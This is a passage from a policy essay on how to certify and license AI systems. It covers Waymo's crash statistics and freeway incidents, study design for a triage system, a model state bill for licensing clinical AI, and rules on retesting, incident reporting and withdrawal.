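| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million |

Detecting a 5% reduction in deaths with driverless cars would take 215 billion miles of driving. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until large numbers of them are on the road.

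The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, including the roads and the pattern of driving, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a quotation in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A developer that updates its software every few weeks does not meet that condition.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million only by coincidence. Their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it uses a national death rate that includes freeways. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for one.

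The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three instead of 58. Because the difference in injury crashes is so large, 1.7 million miles at these rates would have given about a 90% chance of showing that the cars had fewer of them than human drivers.

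The size of the reduction depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction is about 74%. The human rate also includes crashes by drunk, distracted or exhausted drivers, whom Britain's draft principles would exclude. Waymo argues that including them answers the most basic question, which is how its cars change the current situation, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If excluding the impaired and distracted drivers halved the human rate, the reduction would be 64%. Dropping the adjustment for unreported crashes as well would lower it to 48%, which is below the headline figure but still means Waymo's cars have a lower crash rate than human drivers.

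The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raises another problem. Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer occupants who could be injured. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. This answer is convincing, at least for crashes between vehicles.

The company collected and analysed this data itself, so independent checks are valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), handles unreported crashes differently. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps to the federal regulator. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even with the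 doubtful cases included. Counting only those incidents, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than people's in Austin, though the cars had driven few miles there. Waymo later reported a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, so they could both be right. But an evaluator who could choose between them after seeing the results could make the same cars look good or merely decent.

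### Failures that the crash rate did not reveal

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere.

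Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over incursions into construction zones, described more than a dozen of them to the federal regulator in June, and later resumed service. The department concluded that the earlier fixes had not worked.

Two recalls followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The second followed a collision and concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo finished the update for it on 6 November. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Claims Journal adds that federal investigators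 are examining whether an earlier software update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations happened after that update.

The 82% figure could not have revealed the freeway problem, because it covers only surface streets. Freeways account for 22% of police-recorded crashes involving human drivers. Passing stopped school buses is more troubling, because the figure does cover driving on city streets. But a car that passes a bus without hitting a child doesn't add to a count of crashes.

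A clean record is weak evidence about dangers of this kind. Suppose that cars enter active construction zones 20 times a year and each entry has a 2% chance of killing a worker. The cars would have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of going a year without a death, even though they would kill someone every two and a half years on average. Waymo reports no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane incidents, and those incidents don't cast doubt on its results for city streets. A certificate limited to city streets could still rest on the crash data, but it would also need a count of dangerous acts that happened to do no harm.

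### Designing a validation study

Waymo's record shows how its cars perform, but it cannot validate a test score, because no comparable company publishes its mileage and there is nothing to compare the score with. An organisation that certifies many systems could make that comparison. For example, the organisers of the triage certificate could recruit 40 systems from as many developers as possible. All the figures in this example are invented.

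The main outcome is a serious error, meaning advice that could have led to lasting harm. Two clinicians judge each call without knowing who gave the advice or how the system scored, but they can see what happened to the caller over the next 30 days. The organisers count dangerous advice even if the caller ignored it.

**Comparison professionals.** Recently licensed triage nurses take a random share of the calls. Their supervisors should consider them competent but among the weakest of their intake, so that they represent the minimum standard. The organisers choose this group before anyone sees the results.

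At least a third of the systems in the study should have scored below the current passing score, several of them narrowly. A nurse approves every answer before the caller hears it, so a weak system can take part without endangering anyone. Very weak systems draft answers to recorded calls instead. Because the nurse corrects the answers, we can't see how callers would react to the system's own advice, so volunteers also use each system while acting out cases, as in the study by Bean and colleagues.

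**Sample size.** No study can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so the organisers have to decide how large a difference they will tolerate. If nurses and a system both make serious errors in 4% of calls, and the organisers tolerate two percentage points more for the system, each group needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.02² ≈ 1,190 calls

for an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion. Tolerating only one point would take about 4,750. Forty systems with 1,190 calls each, at ten minutes per review and two reviewers per call, would take nearly 16,000 hours of clinicians' time. Reviewing a random half of the calls that everyone agrees were trivial would reduce that considerably, if the organisers weight the results to match.

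**False passes and false fails.** Suppose that 24 systems turn out to meet the standard in practice and 16 do not. The organisers can now see what each possible passing score would have done:

| Passing score | False passes (of 16 systems below the standard) | False fails (of 24 that meet it) | Certified systems that are below the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 1 | 10 of 33 |
| 75 | 6 | 3 | 6 of 27 |
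| 80 | 3 | 8 | 3 of 19 |
| 85 | 1 | 15 | 1 of 10 |

If a false pass is as harmful as a false fail, 75 is the best of these pass marks, with nine errors in total. If a false pass is three times as harmful, 80 is best, and if it is nine times as harmful, 85 is best. If the organisers had followed up only the systems that scored 80 or more, they would have found the three false passes but not the eight good systems they had refused.

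Even forty systems give only a rough estimate of the error rates. Three false passes out of 16 is 19%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 46%, and it is wider if several systems share an underlying model. A passing score chosen to suit one set of systems will also appear more accurate on that set than on the next, so the organisers should keep the same score, apply it to the following year's systems and count the errors again.

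To answer Cizek's other question, whether using the certificate does any good, the organisers could randomly assign some clinics to adopt a certified system and others to carry on as before, then compare delayed emergencies, hospital admissions and deaths. Callers to the same clinic resemble one another, so this takes more people. With *m* callers per clinic and a correlation of *r* between them, the sample has to grow by a factor of

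1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

For 100 callers per clinic and a correlation of 0.01, that is a factor of two. Such a trial would also detect effects that no test of the system can reveal, such as nurses losing skills through lack of practice or people calling about minor headaches because the line is never busy.

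## Writing the licence: scope, liability, renewal and withdrawal

A certificate records what an evaluator found, but someone with legal authority must still decide what the system may do, who compensates the people it harms and how the permission ends. Some American states have begun with regulatory sandboxes, which suspend certain rules for a limited time while officials watch. A sandbox needs much less detail than a permanent licence. According to BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), slides from the board that certifies athletic trainers, four states (Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah) had enacted sandboxes for healthcare AI by June 2026, and seven more had bills pending.

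### Two proposals for licensing clinical AI

Eric Bressman and three colleagues proposed in November 2025 that the United States license AI much as it licenses clinicians. According to Penn LDI, they think the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) practice of reviewing medical software as a device works best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer. A generative AI product may combine one company's model, another's adjustments and a third's plug-ins, and it is unclear which company is accountable. The four would ideally like a new federal board to oversee licensing. The FDA could still assess products before release, which would spare developers from applying to 50 states.

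The Cicero Institute, a think tank, has instead written a bill for individual states to copy. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026, version of 17 August) creates a new type of healthcare provider, a company licensed to operate clinical AI. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators, has posted the same proposal under the title *Clinical AI Services Act*. A member submitted the draft, and it becomes ALEC's official policy only if ALEC's members and board approve it.

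| Clause | Bressman's proposal | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ideally a federal digital licensing board | The director of the state's licensing division, with an advisory board |
| Who tests | The FDA before release, then selected health systems | The director sets benchmarks and may accept outside certification; companies report their own results |
| What they test | Defined competencies, then a supervised pilot | Safety and performance against a reasonably prudent human provider |
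| Scope | Named functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy | Work within the licence class, the system's validated specifications and the standard of care |
| Who is liable | Clinician and institution for restricted or high-risk uses; developer as autonomy grows | The licensed company, with a cap on some damages during the provisional period |
| Renewal | Updated benchmarks every year, plus clinical results | Annual performance reports; the director sets other renewal rules |
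| How it ends | Probation, required fixes, suspension or revocation | Restriction, suspension or revocation, followed by a wind-down plan |

Bressman's proposal is an outline, so many practical details remain open. The bill is specific enough to check clause by clause.

### What the model bill would allow

Whether a system needs a licence under the bill depends on what it does and how serious the patient's condition is. Software that only supplies information never needs one. Software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment needs one only if the condition is critical or time-sensitive and people rely on the software instead of independent judgement. Most systems that act under supervision need a licence, as do all fully autonomous ones. Supervised and autonomous systems could both prescribe any drug except controlled substances.

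These categories are hard to apply before somebody has assessed the patient. A system that advises on headaches mostly deals with conditions for which it needs no licence, but occasionally with a brain haemorrhage. The bill classifies a condition by the information reasonably available at the time. A company whose system never asked whether the pain came on suddenly might therefore argue that the case had looked non-critical.

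Every new licence is provisional, normally for at least two years, though a company can apply for a full one sooner if it has clearly met the benchmarks. During this period the director may, but need not, limit the location, the number of patients or the conditions treated, or require physicians to review a set number of cases first.

The bill's "shot clock" is weaker than automatic approval but still risky. The director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the plan needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company can get a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. The licence lasts 90 days or until the director decides, whichever is sooner. An overloaded office could therefore let an autonomous system start work based only on the company's sworn statement. A system that sees 1,000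 patients a day could treat 90,000 in that time, unless the state's general rules set a cap. A safer default would let the system only draft advice for clinicians to approve, which would still put pressure on a slow office to decide.

The director must set benchmarks that require a system to do at least as well as a reasonably prudent provider in the same or a similar specialty. Prudence has no fixed error rate, so the director would have to turn it into numbers, and the voting rules make strict numbers difficult to adopt. The nine-member advisory board has four healthcare professionals, four experts in fields such as technology or ethics, and one public representative. Any benchmark that creates a new material barrier to entry needs six of their votes and substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and it must be the least restrictive way of addressing that risk. The professionals and the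 public representative have only five votes together, so the four experts could block a higher passing score, whereas lowering the score does not require six votes.

The bill also presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data. This reverses the usual burden of proof in licensing, where the candidate must show competence. It works particularly badly for missed failures, because there are no data on them until they have happened to somebody. The Cicero Institute defends these rules on the grounds that established professions may restrict AI to protect their incomes. That is a fair concern, but a state could address it by having people with no financial interest on either side decide by simple majority.

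Two other clauses could spread an undetected problem. A state would normally have to license a company that already holds a full licence for similar services in another state, without a new provisional period, unless the director finds the other state's rules materially less protective. A false pass in one state could therefore be repeated in many others. The bill also lets some patients bypass limits on location and numbers, including people in areas short of health professionals and people who can't see a suitable clinician in time. These patients need a referral or attestation from a physician, which may be hard to get for the same reasons that they qualify.

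### Who pays for harm

Under the bill, a patient who reasonably relies on a licensed service has a provider–patient relationship with the company and can sue it for failing to meet the standard of care. Each company that runs a supervised or autonomous system must appoint a physician as medical director, but that physician is not automatically liable for what the system does. During the provisional period, the bill caps non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, for companies in substantial compliance. The cap does not apply to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, or to cases of gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct.

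The bill requires insurance comparable to a human specialist's, taking the number of patients into account, and gives the example of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. Suppose one visit in 100,000 leads to a $1 million claim. A physician with 4,000 visits a year would face such a claim about once in 25 years. A system with a million visits a year would face ten annually, or $10 million, more than three times the total cover in the example. The claims could also arrive together, because one faulty update can injure many people in the same week. The compulsory bond for costs that insurance doesn't cover starts at only $50,000. Insurance for AI should therefore be based on the largest group of patients that a single fault could plausibly harm.

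Bressman's version ties liability to autonomy. The clinician and the institution are liable when a clinician supervises the system or the work is high-risk, and developers become liable as supervision loosens. It makes sense to hold clinicians responsible for decisions they make, but a developer could avoid liability by keeping a clinician nominally in charge, even one with thirty seconds per case and no realistic chance of spotting an error. A better rule might divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm. The developer would be liable for a fault in the model, the hospital for using it outside its scope, and the clinician for ignoring a warning that a careful colleague would have noticed.

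### The case against licensing AI

The American Medical Association (AMA) states its position in the title of one of its pages, "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". Delegates at an AMA annual meeting also adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. A resolution proposed to the AMA in 2026 opposes independent licences for AI "providers" and cites an early version of the Cicero bill. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports on an August framework in which the AMA insists that doctors remain central to care.

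The association accepts some delegation, however. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that its October framework for AI agents requires them to earn clinical authority through evidence, and includes four questions to guide liability and licensure. That authority can therefore grow as the evidence improves. The bill gives the licence to a company, so it doesn't license software as a physician either. The disagreement is over whether a licensed person must answer for each clinical decision.

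Eleven organisations, including Public Citizen, unions, patient advocates and a physicians' group, sent a letter in July asking the Federation of State Medical Boards to push state boards to oppose AI prescription renewal until its safety and legality have been reviewed further (Public Citizen, 2026). They warn that human review tends to shrink from continuous to occasional once a pilot is running. They also point out that much of the published evidence comes from simulations or from the companies themselves, and that injured patients may struggle to find out who is responsible or to obtain the records.

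The proposed principles would make a licensed clinician accountable for every diagnosis, prescription and renewal. Patients would be told when AI was involved, and companies would keep records of what information a system used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded.

The letter's strongest evidence also weakens the case for its main demand. If busy physicians approve whatever the computer recommends, as the signatories fear, requiring a physician's approval may protect patients very little. The signatories would answer that boards should demand records of when clinicians override the AI. Those records would help, but a low override rate could mean either that the AI is good or that nobody is checking, so boards would also need blinded reviews. The demand for independent evidence is easier to meet than the letter implies, because independent physicians can assess a system's draft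 decisions without letting it treat anyone on its own.

Supporters reply that delay harms patients too. The Cicero Institute points to closing rural hospitals, scarce specialists and dangerous waiting times, and argues that people will use medical AI whether or not the law provides for it. Existing unregulated use is a good reason to regulate, but the bill would not cover much of it. For example, a chatbot that suggests treatments for a chronic illness directly to patients would need no licence. Shortages are a stronger argument, especially where the alternative is no care, but they support a licence limited to the places and work where care is scarce, rather than a presumption in favour of AI everywhere.

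FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that would write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards. The group would also examine the evidence on AI tools and the regulation of services sold directly to consumers. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, reports that the Federation is pushing for doctor-level standards for tools that diagnose conditions or renew prescriptions. The recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them.

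The model bill gives the licensing division exclusive authority over AI providers and forbids other boards to restrict their lawful use, which would leave those boards almost nothing to decide. The eleven organisations want technology offices to defer to medical boards on clinical questions instead. Medical boards know far more about how care goes wrong, but many have little experience with AI. BOC cites a review of minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards, of which 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023. On a joint panel, the medical board could judge the clinical standard, while statisticians and engineers judge whether the evidence meets it.

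### Garfield AI: licensing the firm

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised an AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law, known as Garfield AI. The SRA authorised the firm without deciding whether software can be a lawyer. Garfield AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, with an AI system guiding them from the first letter to the trial.

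Before approving the firm, the SRA sought assurance that it could check the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk of invented content. The system cannot propose case law, which language models are prone to invent, and it needs the client's approval before taking any step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry professional insurance.

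The SRA therefore licensed a firm with responsible humans, not a model. The SRA can discipline a solicitor whose firm keeps sending out bad claims. The authorisation doesn't depend on a particular version of the software, so it survives updates but provides little evidence of how good the present version is. The checks the SRA announced concerned the firm's processes, which can be sensible even when the system is mediocre.

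A regulator could combine the two approaches by licensing the firm and requiring a current certificate for each system it uses. If a system fails a retest, its certificate lapses and the firm has to do the work another way, but the firm's solicitors keep their licences and their duties to existing clients. The same arrangement could work in medicine, where it would satisfy the AMA's objection to licensing software as a physician and give patients the test evidence that a firm's licence lacks.

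### What the certificate must name

A system's scores can change with its software and instructions as well as its model, so "certified for triage" is too vague. The certificate for the telephone triage service in the previous discussion might read:

> This licence covers Triage Assistant release 4.2, running the 3 March version of model M at the high effort setting with instruction file 17. The system may search drug database D and read the caller's record, but may not book or cancel treatment. It is certified to advise English-speaking adults in this state on how urgently they need care. A nurse must be available to take over within two minutes. The system is not certified for pregnancy or for calls made on behalf of another person.

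The certificate names the databases because a good model will give bad advice if its drug list is out of date. It specifies an available nurse because a system that can safely hand over difficult calls in a staffed call centre may be unsafe on a ship. It should also give the test date, the passing score, the coverage and the upper limit on serious errors, so that a hospital can judge whether the evidence fits its own patients.

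Someone must be able to check that the system in use is the one on the certificate. The model bill requires companies to keep an unalterable record of each version's weights, decision logic and instructions. But it exempts components the company cannot access, such as general-purpose language models. In many products, this exempts the component that most affects the advice. The company could still record the supplier's version number and the full request and response for every case. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the company should rerun a fixed set of cases every night and check for unexpected changes in the answers.

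The bill requires companies to keep these version records for only two years, but it requires insurance to continue after a company closes for as long as patients can sue, plus one year. In a state with a two-year limit on lawsuits, the insurance would run for three years, so the records needed to settle a late claim could be gone before the insurance ends. Companies should keep the records for at least as long as patients can sue.

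### Which changes require a retest

The bill makes no provision for retesting after an update. It limits a company to work consistent with the specifications it submitted, and lets the director suspend a licence when performance declines, but a decline becomes visible only after patients have used the new version. A licence could instead sort changes in advance:

| Change | Requirement | Reason |
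|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Full retest and renewed supervision | Any ability may have changed |
| New patient group, task or degree of independence | Full test of the added work, partial retest of the rest | The old sample did not cover it |
| Rewritten instructions, a new tool or a lower effort setting | Partial retest across all areas | A small edit can have distant effects |
| Compressed model to reduce running costs | Partial retest across all areas | Compression can alter answers |
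| New edition of the same drug database | Partial retest of affected drugs and some others | Some answers should change, and most should not |
| New billing page or faster servers | Notice, with evidence that answers are unchanged | Clinical work is unaffected |

Any change not in the table should require a partial retest unless the evaluator decides otherwise. Emergency fixes need an exception, because leaving a dangerous fault in place for three weeks of testing could be worse than an imperfect repair. The company could apply the fix at once and have a clinician check the affected cases until the retest is done.

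A partial retest can require little expert grading if the old and new versions answer the same cases. If they make the same recommendation in 1,940 of 2,000 cases, experts need to grade only the other 60. Suppose both answers are acceptable in 30 of these, and in the other 30 the old version is right 22 times and the new one 8 times. If the versions were equally good, a split this unfavourable to the new one would occur less than 1% of the time, so the update has probably made the system worse. The new version makes about 14 more errors per 2,000 cases, an increase of 0.7 percentage points. This comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, but the original certification already allowed for those.

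The comparison for each update should always include the version that passed the last full test. Suppose a system has a 2% error rate and each update is allowed to add at most 0.2 percentage points. Six updates could each pass a comparison with the previous version and together raise the rate to 3.2%, above a limit of 3%.

The FDA has a related method for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. This works well for changes such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new scanner, where the engineers know what should improve and can measure it.

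A plan is much less useful for replacing the language model behind a general medical adviser, because nobody can list in advance everything the new model will do differently. The plan would amount to a promise to rerun the full test. For the narrower changes in the table, a certifier could borrow the FDA's method and agree the test cases and passing score with clinical experts and the developer's competitors before anyone builds the update.

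### Renewal and incident reports

A certificate should expire even if the developer changes nothing, because medicine, law and the system's mix of clients still change. Bressman and his colleagues propose retesting systems on updated benchmarks every year and having the board review clinical results. The questions should be new, since a developer may have trained its latest version on last year's.

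New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. Exam boards usually adjust for this by repeating some questions, which increases the risk of leaks. With AI, the evaluator can instead give both tests to last year's frozen version. If it scored 88% on the old questions and scores 84% on the new ones, the new test is about four points harder for that system, and the evaluator can use this when adjusting the passing score. The frozen version must predate both sets of questions, which is another reason to preserve old versions.

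Incident reports should reveal problems between renewals. The model bill requires companies to report near misses and serious malfunctions as well as injuries, but sets no deadline. In slides from a public meeting, the State of Utah lists the lack of standard reporting for near misses, bias and adverse events among its regulatory gaps. Without a standard, a company that records every near miss will look more dangerous than one that records none. Patients, pharmacists and nurses should also be able to report directly to the regulator, because a company may not notice the harm or may choose to ignore it.

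The licence can state how many incidents trigger a response. Suppose that a system working at its certified error rate causes an average of two confirmed serious errors a month, and that errors occur independently. Five or more will occur by chance in about 5% of months, and seven or more in about 0.5%. Five could trigger an expert review, and seven an automatic return to closer supervision. If a fault tripled the true rate to six a month, the first month would have about a 71% chance of triggering a review and a 39% chance of triggering the return to closer supervision. A single error should still trigger a response if it reveals a fault that is likely to recur, such as a wrong dose stored in the drug database.

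### Suspension and withdrawal

Unlike suspending a physician, suspending a model can close a service in every hospital that uses it. Suppose a system sees 10,000 patients a day and a new fault seriously harms two of them. If one patient in 2,000 would suffer serious harm without the service, shutting it down completely would harm five people a day, more than the fault does. If the fault affects only the system's work on blood thinners, which 500 of the patients take, suspending only that work would prevent both injuries and harm about one patient every four days.

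The certificate should divide the work into parts that the company can switch off separately. If a fault could be in any part, the better options are to return to the last certified version or have clinicians approve every decision. Both need preparation. To return to the old version, the company must have kept it working, and a supplier may have retired the model it depends on. Shutting the whole system down immediately is right when it does more harm than its absence would, or when other care is available and nobody can yet tell how far the fault extends.

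Withdrawal must also reach copies outside the company's control. If a hospital runs the system on its own computers, revoking the certificate does nothing until somebody turns the system off. Each copy could check a public register daily and stop accepting new cases if its certificate has been suspended. A copy that cannot reach the register should switch to supervised work after a day or two, so that a network failure doesn't close an emergency department.

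The register should also show which certificates depend on the same underlying model. If one company finds that a model misreads a common laboratory unit, every other company using that model needs to know the same day. Bressman and his colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models and their corrective plans. Naming the underlying model in each entry would make such warnings possible.

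Patients still need care and access to their records after a system closes. The model bill requires each company to have a wind-down plan and to transfer patient data to a named successor within 72 hours of insolvency, revocation or leaving the market. This is one of the bill's best clauses, but a patient about to run out of insulin may need help sooner. The plan should also name the clinicians who will take urgent cases on the first day.

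### Paying the evaluator

Candidates for human professions pay exam fees too, but an exam board with thousands of candidates loses almost nothing if one fails and goes elsewhere. An AI evaluator might have only ten clients, so refusing to certify one could cost it a tenth of its income, and the other nine would notice. Even an honest evaluator may start to give borderline answers the benefit of the doubt.

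The regulator can weaken this incentive by collecting the fees itself, assigning evaluators at random and paying them the same whatever the result. Evaluators should not sell advice to the developers they assess or own shares in them. The regulator should also record every attempt, so that a developer can't try three evaluators and publish only the pass. Both proposals would still leave some conflicts of interest. The health systems that supervise Bressman's "residencies" may want to buy the product, and licensing fees under the Cicero Institute's bill are meant to cover the regulator's running costs, which gives the regulator a reason to want more licensees.

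The model bill allows the director to recognise independent certifiers but does not require their use. A state that relies on them should test them, and could do so by submitting disguised systems that it knows to be below the standard, perhaps deliberately weakened versions of a certified one. If a certifier refuses all of 30 such systems, the state can be 95% confident that it passes fewer than 10% of systems like them. A certifier that passes several should lose its authorisation, and the regulator should have another certifier retest the systems it certified.
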